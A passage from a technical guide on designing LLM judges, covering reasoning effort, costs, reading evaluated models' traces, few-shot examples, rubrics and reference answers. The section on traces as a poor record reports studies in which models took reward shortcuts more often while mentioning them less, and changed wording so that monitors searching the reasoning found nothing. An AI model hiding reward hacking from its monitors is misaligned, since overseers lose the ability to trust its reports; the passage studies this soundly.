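Judges with a key did gain on the general tasks, where Laddha and colleagues also showed them the correct option. Qwen3 4B improved by 23 points on WinoGrande. Laddha and colleagues attribute the gain to the several steps needed to work out what a pronoun refers to, but a judge shown the correct option does not need to work this out. The difficulty may be in finding the final choice in a long solution and comparing it with the key. WinoGrande labels its options 1 and 2, and the scoring program had to convert these to A and B. If the judges saw the original labels, they had to make the same conversion, which is easier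 when they can write out their reasoning than when they must answer in a single word.

The very small judges also gained on maths, although the prompt gave them the correct answer. A model with 0.6 billion parameters seems to benefit from intermediate steps even when comparing a solution with an answer key.

Judges without an answer key gained little from chain-of-thought on knowledge questions. Longer reasoning can help a judge add three subtotals, but it can't supply a medical fact the judge doesn't know. It may also lead the judge to a false claim that it then relies on.

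A better rule is that reasoning helps when the verdict depends on a step the judge can do only by writing it out. For most models, arithmetic without an answer key is such a step, while checking whether two numbers match is one only for the weakest models. Recalling a fact usually isn't such a step.

Some of the remaining difference may come from the experiments themselves. Zhang and colleagues compared long reasoning with a short explanation, while Laddha and colleagues compared it with a single word. The labels in the second study also look imperfect. Even when shown the correct option, the best judges all scored only about 88% on two science tests and just under 80% on HellaSwag, whether or not they reasoned. So many different models are unlikely to get such similar scores by failing to match letters. It is more likely that the program that produced the labels misread some of the solutions.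 Such errors would make small differences on these tests harder to detect, but they could hardly produce a gain of 20 points.

The direct test would be to have the same judges grade the same solutions with and without the key, and with and without reasoning. Laddha and colleagues did not test judging without the key and leave it to future work.

### Competition maths, where structure matters

A reference solution helps a judge grade a proof, but a correct proof may take a different route, so the judge can't just match the two. It still has to do some of the reasoning itself.

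*Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) compared ways of prompting five models on two collections of human-graded competition solutions, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. Letting the judge reason freely did not significantly change its agreement with the human grades and often made it less consistent. Having it reason in a prescribed structure often improved agreement compared with scoring without reasoning. This benefit was greatest for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1. That may be because these models already reason at length, so asking them to think freely adds little, while a structure directs their reasoning to what the graders care about.

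The most reliable prompt was simpler still and instructed the judge to compare the student's solution explicitly with the reference answer in one pass. It ranked among the top three methods for all five models and first for three. G-Eval, whose steps are written in advance, consistently did worse than such simpler methods. The instruction to compare also adds structure, so part of the prompt's success may come from telling the judge what to do with the reference, not only from supplying it.

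### Translations, summaries and images

Many judges grade work that has no single right answer. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared five pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models as graders of translations and news summaries. Every model used GEMBA-MQM prompts for the translations and G-Eval prompts for the summaries.

On SummEval, a set of summaries that people scored for four qualities, the non-reasoning model in all five pairs had the higher average correlation with the human scores. DeepSeek V3 reached 0.40, for example, and its reasoning counterpart R1 0.35. On English–German translations, V3 led R1 by 0.49 to 0.36. OpenAI's o3-mini was the exception on these translations, reaching 0.58 at high effort against 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini, but Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason, scored slightly higher, at 0.59.

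Of the four qualities, only consistency, meaning whether a summary agrees with its source article, mainly requires checking. If reasoning helps with checking, it should improve consistency ratings. It did for DeepSeek, whose correlation rose from 0.33 for V3 to 0.57 for R1, and for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the other three pairs, the reasoning model did worse on consistency too. So a model that can reason does not necessarily use that ability to check what the prompt asks about.

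These comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning less well than switching it on and off in one model would. R1 differs from V3 in its later training, and Larionov and colleagues only assume that GPT-4o-mini is the closest relative of o3-mini. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Results from Laddha and colleagues show that it also matters whose scores count as correct, since a judge that agrees with large models doesn't necessarily agree with people. Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning share a base model. On 80 conversations, Phi-4-Reasoning's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with those of two much larger models, compared with only 0.21 for Phi-4. But on summaries, Phi-4's scores correlated slightly better with human scores, at 0.52 against 0.48. The two tests also used different material, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain.

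In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models as judges of paired answers about images. Each model considered one criterion at a time, wrote a detailed justification and then named the better answer. Even after writing justifications, several open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters were right only 50% to 55% of the time on open-ended answers such as image descriptions, where guessing would be right about half the time.

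A larger model often helped more, but not always. On open-ended answers, Qwen2.5-VL rose from 54% with 7 billion parameters to 64% with 72 billion. InternVL3 rose only from 62% to 65% when its size grew nearly tenfold, and the larger version was slightly worse on answers to maths and science questions.

Among the commercial models, the advantage of built-in reasoning depended on what they judged. On open-ended answers, GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, scored 69.6%, about the same as the reasoning models o3 (69.2%), GPT-5 (68.5%) and o4-mini (69.7%). On the quality of step-by-step solutions, GPT-4o scored 69.8%, while the three reasoning models scored between 77% and 81%. These averages combine gains on some criteria with losses on others. GPT-5 was 10 points better than GPT-4o at spotting invented details in open-ended answers, but 18 points worse at judging expressiveness.

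Extra training in reasoning doesn't always produce a better judge, either. Xiong and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL 7B that had become better at solving problems after such training. When judging step-by-step solutions, they were less likely than the original model to detect that one answer was better on one criterion and worse on another. Their training had rewarded only correct final answers, which may have taught them to look for a single overall winner.

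### Levels of effort, and the price

Many providers let users choose how much a model reasons. Larionov and colleagues found that o3-mini's correlation with human scores on English–German translations rose from 0.47 at low effort to 0.52 at medium and 0.58 at high. On Chinese–English translations, it rose from 0.49 to 0.57. Effort made almost no difference for summaries, where the SummEval average was 0.34 at low, 0.33 at medium and 0.34 at high.

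Even for translation, extra reasoning didn't help when the scores were used to rank whole translation systems, because errors on single translations largely cancel out in the average. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini picked the better of two systems 92.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% at high effort. GPT-4o-mini also reached 92.8%.

The length of the reasoning is a poor guide to whether an individual verdict is right. At high effort, o3-mini's scores for translations were a little closer to the human ones when it had reasoned for longer, but the correlation was only 0.12, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in its errors. Length was more closely related to the score itself (a correlation of −0.47), as the model wrote more about translations it rated as bad, whether or not people agreed.

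Laddha and colleagues estimate that a reasoned verdict costs almost 800 times as much as a one-word verdict. They leave out the cost of the prompt and assume the judge uses its full allowance of 8,192 tokens. With the 600-token prompt and the strong judge's prices from the earlier example, the ratio would be about 75 even if the judge used all 8,192 tokens.

At those prices, 500 tokens of reasoning add 0.6 cents to each verdict. If the reasoning raises accuracy by 5.7 points, as it did for Qwen3 8B, it pays for itself when a wrong verdict costs more than about 11 cents. With 3,000 tokens, that break-even cost rises to 63 cents, or to $3.60 if accuracy improves by only one point. Where reasoning lowers accuracy, as it did for Phi-4 on GSM-Plus, it isn't worth paying for.

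The number of tokens also varies with the material. Reasoning multiplied Qwen3 4B's token use by 11.2 on a set of general instructions and by 3.4 on a set of safety prompts. Anyone budgeting for reasoning should therefore measure token use on their own data.

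## Letting the judge read the evaluated model's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. A developer with access to the trace can put it in the judge's prompt next to the answer. The trace is evidence for the judge to weigh and is separate from any reasoning the judge does itself, so a judge may read a trace several pages long even when it is only allowed a one-word reply.

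At the strong judge's prices from the earlier example, adding a 3,000-token trace to the judge's input costs 0.6 cents per verdict, as much as having the judge write 500 tokens of reasoning. Producing the trace costs nothing extra because the evaluated model has already written it.

### More to check, and more to be persuaded by

A judge that sees only a short answer, and doesn't know the fact in question, can only guess whether the answer is right. The model's reasoning can show the judge where the answer might be wrong. In an example from *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), a model is asked when Toyota first came to the United States and answers 1958, while the reference answer is 1957. In its reasoning trace, the model considers that some sources might give 1957 for the first import, but settles on 1958.

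Another of their examples shows how a trace can mislead a judge. When asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is, a model answered Amanda Kessel. The correct answer is Lisa Stelly. The trace describes Kessel as a fan who took part in the video and as the girlfriend of a friend of the band. These details give a judge that doesn't know the correct answer reasons to accept the wrong one. A trace normally ends with arguments for the answer it leads to, so it is much like one-sided advocacy.

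### Verdicts with and without the trace

Tu and colleagues measured which effect is larger. They drew 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), GSM8K (school maths) and MATH500 (competition maths). Three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the answers, and ten models served as judges. Each judge saw the question and the answer, with or without the reasoning trace, but no reference answer. With no reasoning of its own, it had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

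A Qwen3 8B judge grading Qwen3 32B's answers to Natural Questions accepted 63.8% of them without the reasoning trace and 93.6% with it, though only 35.6% were correct. Showing the judge the trace lowered its agreement with the correct labels from 54.6% to 41.2% and raised the number of wrong answers it accepted from 184 to 292, out of 322.

Stronger judges did better, but not with every model's traces. The table gives agreement with the correct labels on Natural Questions (in %, without the trace → with it):

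| Judge | Answers by Qwen3 8B (23.2% correct) | Answers by Qwen3 32B (35.6% correct) | Answers by DeepSeek V3.1 (46.4% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 58.2 → 33.2 | 54.6 → 41.2 | 75.8 → 50.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6 → 28.4 | 39.8 → 36.8 | 77.8 → 47.0 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 → 74.0 | 74.6 → 72.0 | 88.0 → 51.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 63.4 → 76.2 | 64.0 → 67.4 | 80.4 → 49.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8 → 84.0 | 73.0 → 70.4 | 90.0 → 55.8 |

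Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in judging Qwen3 8B's answers rose by 8.2 points when it could read the reasoning trace. At 0.6 cents per trace, that would pay for itself if a wrong verdict cost more than about 7 cents. But the gain came from Claude being stricter on a set where most answers were wrong. With the trace, it accepted 29 of the 384 wrong answers instead of 110, but it also rejected 51 of the 116 correct ones instead of 11. With the same error rates on an even mix of correct and wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen from about 81% to 74%. The trace is therefore useful only if the user mainly wants to avoid false acceptances and the judge reacts to it as Claude did. The instruction to reply "uncertain" if in any doubt may have made Claude stricter, because models often question their own answers in their traces.

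The answers by DeepSeek V3.1 are the most worrying case. GPT-4o and Claude judged them very accurately without the reasoning trace. With it, both judges' accuracy fell close to 50%, and GPT-4o accepted 91.6% of the answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's traces are so well organised that even wrong answers look sound, though they did not test this separately.

On easy maths problems, showing the judge the trace can raise its agreement while making it worse at catching wrong answers. When Qwen3 8B judged its own GSM8K answers, seeing the traces raised its agreement from 75.2% to 94.6%. But 94% of those answers were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored almost the same. Qwen3 8B accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers with the trace, compared with 12 without it.

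### Irrelevant sentences in the trace

To find out what in a trace sways a judge, Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant statements, such as "the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days", to traces for Natural Questions. They then made the statements false one after another, for example by changing 365 days to 100. Neither change affects whether the answer is correct, so a judge that checked only the answer would have ignored both.

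Adding a few irrelevant facts, such as ones about planets and boiling water, was enough to cut acceptance sharply. Placed at the start of the trace, they lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. Since 44.8% of the answers were correct, DeepSeek then rejected nearly every correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B's rate barely changed, at 92.8%. Placed at the end of the trace, the same facts lowered GPT-4o's rate only to 39.2%.

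Whether the inserted statements were false mattered less than whether they were relevant. Making them all false lowered Qwen3 8B from 61.0% to 47.6% but raised GPT-4o slightly, from 18.4% to 23.4%. Tu and colleagues conclude that judges respond to both the fluency and the factual accuracy of a trace, but the evidence for fluency is much stronger. A judge that relies on fluency will accept a wrong answer if the reasoning behind it reads smoothly.

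### Missing steps

Some flaws leave no sign in the text that a judge could notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took explanations that a model had written for moral judgements about images and planted one type of error in each: an omission (a necessary premise or step removed), a contradiction within the explanation, or a hallucination (an invented detail). They then asked 800 people, each reading one explanation, whether the reasoning contained an error, and gave six models the same task.

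| Planted error | Noticed by people | Noticed by models (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Hallucination | 66% | 50–88% |

About 16% of people also reported an error in explanations that had none, so their real ability to spot omissions is lower than the table's figure. Asking a model again doesn't help much either. When Park and colleagues showed a model each explanation five times, it caught every contradiction every time but missed 58% of the omissions all five times. Omissions were also the most common flaw in the six models' unaltered explanations.

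A better prompt helps more than repetition. The judge caught 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors, and 79% when the prompt described the error types. In both cases, it raised false alarms on 20% of sound explanations. Asking specifically about omissions increased detection to 90%, but also increased false alarms to 50%.

Tone affected the human readers as well. They noticed errors 50% of the time when the explanation used words like "perhaps" and 41% when it used words like "definitely". Park and colleagues did not repeat this test with the models. They note that some readers may have thought an omitted step was too obvious to state, which is sometimes a fair reading.

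### Which steps decided the answer

Developers often want a judge to find the step at which a model went right or wrong, whether to diagnose a failure or to reward good steps in training. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether judges can do this. They define the importance of a step by how much it changes the chance that the model will reach the final answer it actually gave:

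importance of a step = chance of that answer after the step − chance of that answer before the step

To estimate these chances, they cut the trace at each step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same answer. A step counts as consequential if it moves the chance by more than ten percentage points.

Similar sentences can differ greatly on this measure. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, but this sentence changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

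Consequential steps are rare, making up about 2% of the steps in maths solutions by Qwen3 1.7B with its thinking mode off. Du and colleagues asked four models to rate the importance of each step and scored how well the ratings picked out the consequential ones. The best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training models for the task helped more on solutions with a wrong final answer, where they reached roughly half the maximum, than on solutions with a correct one, where they reached only 10% to 20%.

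Part of the success on wrong solutions may come from an easy pattern, since the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer. This suggests that the model went wrong at the end, not through errors in earlier steps. A judge that approves of every earlier step would miss that kind of mistake.

A judge can fail this test and still grade answers well. A step may be logically necessary but score zero because the model would almost certainly have reached the same result anyway. The study also covers only traces from small models. Its results are mainly a warning for people who use a judge to explain why a model gave its answer.

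### Why a trace can be a poor record

A judge could check every step correctly and still be misled if the trace doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The model may have settled on the answer before it started writing. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3 1.7B, with thinking on, 100 personal stories and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one step that affected the verdict. When the prompt included a cue in the author's favour, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but only 15% of the responses contained such a step, and the model followed the cue 95% of the time.

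Reasoning traces that omit what influenced the answer are mostly a problem on easy tasks. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot gave 11 models hints about the answer. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them in the trace, but hints that required computation had little effect. When a model has to write out its working to get the answer, the trace is more likely to reflect how it got there.

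Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task) also applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) reproduces the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google reports that wording about shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

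In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, such wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. A judge reading the later traces would have thought the model was behaving better, when it was cheating more. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so the traces still had some use, but a trace that mentioned no shortcut had become much weaker evidence that the model had taken none.

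Leaving the reasoning trace out of the reward may not fully protect it from training pressure. *Research note optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* reports that penalising a model's final output can also change its reasoning. When training penalised the phrase "ground truth", the model typically wrote "the answer" instead, so a judge searching for the original phrase would have found nothing.

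For this reason, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reads traces cautiously when it investigates why a model misbehaved. It also looks at what alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs.

### When a trace helps

The judge must be able to check the steps. Tu and colleagues point out that checking a whole chain of reasoning is usually harder than judging the final answer, so a judge that does poorly on answers alone is unlikely to do well with the trace. A judge that does well on answers alone can still do badly with the trace, as GPT-4o did when it fell from 88.0% to 51.6% on DeepSeek's answers.

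The judge must also be able to check the steps from the page. It can check a line of algebra this way, but it can check a claim about who appeared in a music video only if it has learned the fact or can look it up. Even in maths, the measured benefit is small so far. On 140 MATH500 answers, half of them correct, the trace lowered agreement for five of six judges, including GPT-4o (95.7% to 90.0%) and Qwen3 14B (80.0% to 56.4%). Only Llama 3.1 8B improved, from 52.9% to 63.6%. A judge that can write out its checks might do better, but Tu and colleagues did not test one.

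Finally, the evaluated model's training should not have rewarded or punished what it wrote in its reasoning. A developer can check this for its own models, but an outside user usually has to rely on what the provider says. If the judge's scores are used as the training reward, showing the judge the reasoning creates the pressure that makes reasoning unreliable as evidence.

Running the judge with and without traces on a labelled sample is an inexpensive way to test whether they help. The sample should include many wrong answers, and false acceptances and false rejections should be counted separately, because a single accuracy figure hid both the damage on GSM8K and the correct answers Claude rejected by being too strict.

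## Few-shot examples, and their rivals the rubric and the reference answer

A few graded cases from the labelled sample used to test a judge can also serve as few-shot examples in the judge's prompt. Those cases must then come out of the test sample, because the prompt already contains their grades. A rubric or a reference answer can take the place of the examples, usually in fewer tokens, so examples justify their length only if they help the judge more than either would.

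### What a graded example can show

This short prompt contains two examples for a judge that grades answers to science questions:

> Grade each answer from 0 to 3.
>
> Question: Why does ice float on water? Answer: It is less dense than liquid water. Grade: 3
>
> Question: Why is the sky blue? Answer: It has to do with the light. Grade: 1
>
> Question: Why does metal feel colder than wood? Answer: (the new answer) Grade:

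The instruction gives a scale but doesn't define the grades. The first example can show the judge that a short answer may earn full marks, and the second that a vague one still earns a point. Both also show the output format, a single number. Neither helps if the judge lacks the relevant fact, that metal feels colder because it conducts heat away from the hand faster. A reference answer would supply that fact, and a rubric could state the rule about vague answers.

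### Examples, rubrics, references and reasoning on the same test

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared all four on RewardBench. The judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each saw every pair of answers in both orders. The baseline prompt contained only the user's request and the two answers, with built-in reasoning off. Jayarao and colleagues then added three, five or seven decided pairs, a rubric written for that type of item, or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also tried combining repeated verdicts and switching reasoning on. The results for the largest judge were (accuracy in %, computation relative to the baseline):

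| Qwen3 4B with | Ordinary chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 examples | 92.0 | 65.5 | 90.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 3.7 |
| 5 examples | 93.3 | 68.9 | 91.4 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 5.8 |
| 7 examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
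| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Repeated verdicts | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Built-in reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Seven examples raised average accuracy by 4.5 points but took about eight times the computation, while reasoning raised it by 10.5 points for less than twice the computation. Most of the gain from examples came from the first three. On maths and code, going from three examples to seven didn't raise accuracy further, as one would expect if examples can't show a judge how to solve the item. On those tasks, a reference answer added 8.6 points and reasoning added 19. The judge needed little extra computation to read the reference answer, but that figure leaves out the computation Claude used to write it.

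The exception was safety, where the rubric reached 95.3%, ahead of seven examples (91.7%) and reasoning (87.7%). Whether a refusal is good depends on a chosen policy, and a judge can't work out that policy by reasoning if it isn't in the prompt. But Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each part of the dataset, and the one for dangerous requests begins by stating that the correct behaviour is to refuse. A general safety rubric wouldn't have this advantage, because a company judging live traffic would first have to work out which requests are dangerous, which is often the hard part.

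They write that the rubric did best on safety at every model size, but their own results for the smallest judge contradict this. That judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 47.8% with the baseline prompt, 44.0% with the rubric and 58.0% with seven examples. It also failed to give a readable verdict on 3% to 7% of items with the baseline prompt. The rubric raised that rate to as much as 16%, and five examples cut it to zero. The 4-billion-parameter judge almost always followed the output format anyway.

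Jayarao and colleagues also tested the 4B judge for bias on 1,000 items, by changing something irrelevant and counting how often the verdict stayed the same:

| Change | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Add that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Attribute an answer to ChatGPT, Qwen3 or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Attribute an answer to a member of a demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
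| Add an unrelated sentence, such as one about volunteering at an animal shelter | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Pad the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Reasoning helped in every test, though padding still changed about one verdict in six. None of these tests included examples or a rubric in the prompt, so the study can't show whether either protects against these biases. In another test in 23 languages, reasoning raised average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%.

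### What examples cost once the provider caches them

Eight times the computation does not have to cost eight times as much, because the examples are the same on every call. The study's estimate counts the full cost of the prompt each time, but if the examples come at the start, a provider can process them once, store the result and charge less for reusing it. Prompt caching, as this is called, works only while the beginning of the prompt matches exactly, so the new item has to come after the examples, and editing an example means paying full price again on the next call. Stored prompts also expire, so caching suits a large batch or steady traffic better than an occasional verdict.

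The study also counts reading a token and writing one as roughly equal work, while providers charge much more for writing. Take seven examples of 600 tokens each and the strong judge's earlier prices of $2 and $12 per million input and output tokens. Discounts for cached input vary, so the 90% used here is an assumption:

| Addition | Calculation | Extra cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Seven examples, not cached | 4,200 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.84 cents |
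| Seven examples, cached | 4,200 × $0.20 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.084 cents |
| 500 tokens of reasoning | 500 × $12 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.6 cents |

Seven examples cost more than the reasoning without caching, but about a seventh as much with it. The study's own figures show the same reversal. Jayarao and colleagues list the computation for input and output separately, which gives a rough idea of the token counts. At the prices above, adding seven examples makes the 4B judge's verdict about 4.8 times as expensive as the baseline if the prompt isn't cached and 1.6 times if it is, while reasoning makes it 3.5 times as expensive. Examples therefore use more computation than reasoning, and they cost more for users who can't cache, but not for a high-volume service that reuses one prompt.

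If the 4B judge's gains carried over to a judge with these prices, cached examples would be worth their cost once a wrong verdict cost about 2 cents. Switching from examples to reasoning would be worth the extra cost above about 9 cents. Examples would be the better choice only between those two figures, and even there the rubric is a cheaper alternative. It makes the 4B judge's verdict only about 1.25 times as expensive, even without caching, and it raised accuracy slightly more than seven examples did.

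### How many examples, and which ones

The best-known early result on examples comes from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three of them: a win for the first answer, a win for the second, and a tie. On near-identical answers, its consistency, meaning the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped order, rose from 65% to 77.5%. Zheng and colleagues warned that consistent verdicts may still be wrong and that the examples might introduce new biases, and they kept the prompt without examples as their default. The tie example may explain part of the gain, since a tie was often the sensible verdict on such similar answers.

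Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested LLM judges with up to 128 examples in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*. GPT-4o rated a model's answers to school maths problems from 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of its ratings changed when it rated the same answers again, but the ratings became more consistent as the number of examples grew. However, a model had written the ratings and reasons in the examples, and GPT-4o itself judged whether the new evaluations were better. The study is therefore good evidence that many examples make a judge's ratings more consistent, but weak evidence that they make them more accurate.

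Adding more examples can make a judge agree less with human grades. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026) had Llama models grade interviews with applicants to healthcare courses for qualities such as empathy. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered grades that penalises large misses more than small ones. On one interview question, agreement rose from 0.215 without examples to 0.363 with three, taken from near the bottom, the middle and near the top of the human grades. With four or five examples, agreement fell, and the judge's scores moved towards the grade of the last example.

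The spread of grades among the examples also mattered. The models tended to grade too generously, and examples with only high grades made this worse. Examples with only low grades didn't show the judge what a very good answer looked like. Picking the three past answers most similar to the new one also failed, because most applicants had done well, so the three had similar grades. The best version of this method reached 0.329, still below the fixed set. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for school essays. A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay helped, while essays chosen for their similarity pulled grades towards the latest examples.

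Huynh and colleagues achieved a bigger gain by giving each quality its own prompt with its own three examples, after a first call had tidied up the transcript. Agreement rose to 0.533. With nine qualities, this takes ten calls per interview.

Examples that contain only a grade may also interfere with a model's built-in reasoning. In *MedUPS* (2026), a test on uncommon medical cases, five examples giving only the answer lowered the accuracy of every open model and both frontier models. According to the paper, the models probably copied the short format and reasoned less. They were making diagnoses, not grading them, but a reasoning judge could react the same way.

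### The balance of accepted and rejected examples

For a judge that accepts or rejects answers, the share of accepted cases among the examples can shift the verdicts. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave Llama 3.1 8B four examples at a time and had it compare answers about videos with reference answers. On 200 answers from one dataset, of which people accepted 56.5%, the results were:

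| Examples accepted / rejected | Answers the judge accepted | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 3 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 / 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 / 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 / 1 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

The set with mostly accepted examples raised the judge's acceptance rate by about 30 points on one dataset and about 20 on a second. The set with mostly rejected examples did not lower it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards accepting, so accepted examples reinforce that bias and rejected ones first have to overcome it. They did not measure this directly.

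The total number of errors hardly changed. The judge made 73 with the unbalanced set and between 63 and 82 with the others, so a check of overall accuracy would have missed the problem. If a wrong acceptance costs $9 and a wrong rejection $1, as in the earlier example, the errors in the 200 verdicts cost $601 when most of the examples are accepted ones and $327 when most are rejected ones.

The evidence for this one-sided effect is weak because it comes from one small judge and one set of examples for each kind of imbalance, and the set with mostly accepted examples also had a different mix of question types. But balancing the examples is free, and developers who illustrate a task with only good answers will end up with the risky kind of set.

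### Past mistakes and past decisions as examples

A judge's own errors seem a natural source of examples. Whenever a person overturns a verdict, the developer stores the case with the corrected grade, and a search adds it to the prompt when a similar case comes up. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar setup. Seven models decided refund, warranty and similar requests under written policies, with three very similar past cases in the prompt. The requests were close calls, such as a guest who wants a refund because the hot water in a holiday flat runs out after ten minutes.

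Some models followed the recorded decisions. When Yao and colleagues changed the three decisions from "deny" to "approve" and left the facts alone, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate rose by 39 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions. Mistakes in stored decisions can therefore spread to new ones. When a keyword search picked the cases and every stored decision was wrong, DeepSeek's decisions moved 25 points towards the wrong ones. A warning in the prompt that past decisions might be wrong reduced the 39-point effect to 22 points.

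The largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not follow wrong decisions from the store, but similar cases still made them worse. With correctly decided cases in the prompt, they agreed with the human consensus 20 and 15 points less often than with no cases. A contrast effect probably explains much of this. Having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to a past guest's case of having none. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial, even with the decisions removed.

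Yao and colleagues wrote the cases for the experiment and chose requests that DeepSeek found difficult, so the effects may be smaller on ordinary material. Still, the results are a reason to turn a recurring mistake into a line in the rubric instead of storing it as an example. Recorded decisions on a different request under the same policy had little effect on DeepSeek, so a stored correction may help only with near-copies of the original case. A rubric rule applies to every case. It also stays the same from call to call, so the provider can cache it, unlike examples that change with each item.

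### Where rubrics and references help or hurt

Examiners often write both a rubric and a sample solution, so exams are a good place to compare the two. In *GradeLegal* (2026), a study of German law exams, quadratic weighted kappa in public law was 0.113 with a general prompt, 0.423 with a sample solution and 0.709 with a rubric. In criminal law, it rose from 0.067 to 0.205 with the sample solution and to 0.270 with the rubric. Supplying both gave the most consistently good results.

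In computer science, the reference solution mattered more than the rubric. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports that removing the reference solution from the prompt raised a small Gemini model's average error from 3.3 to 4.1 points per exam and made it grade too generously instead of too strictly. Removing the rubric's breakdown of marks left the error almost unchanged, at about 3.2, but the prompt still contained separate grading guidelines, which may have partly made up for the missing breakdown. The difference between the subjects makes sense if a computer science answer can usually be checked against a solution, while a legal argument can be good in several ways and its grade depends on how the examiners weigh them.

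A reference answer can make a judge worse when many different answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing the judges the original article made their complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. A judge that compares a summary with another good summary may well treat harmless differences as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

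The same problem appears in proofs. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, found that o3-mini sometimes marked students down for taking a different route from the instructor's, although they told it in the prompt that the solutions need not match. The instructor's solution was still the most useful addition in their preliminary test. It raised agreement with human graders on the quality of long proofs from 35% to 40%, while a single graded example lowered it to 13%. The test covered only four problems, so the small gain could be chance, but the example also lowered agreement on writing quality, from 65% to 25%. A single example may be worse than none because it shows only one point on the scale.

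Rubrics can also make grading worse. For essays from the IELTS English test, *Learning to Grade Efficiently* (2026) found that a prompt with examples did better without the detailed official criteria (0.566) than with them (0.485). IELTS publishes its criteria, so the model had probably learned them already. A rubric also doesn't stop a judge from confusing neighbouring grades. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, gave a 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judge both a rubric and a reference answer for school science questions. Kappa was 0.51 when the judge chose between two labels and 0.34 when it chose among five, and it often confused "correct" with "partially correct".

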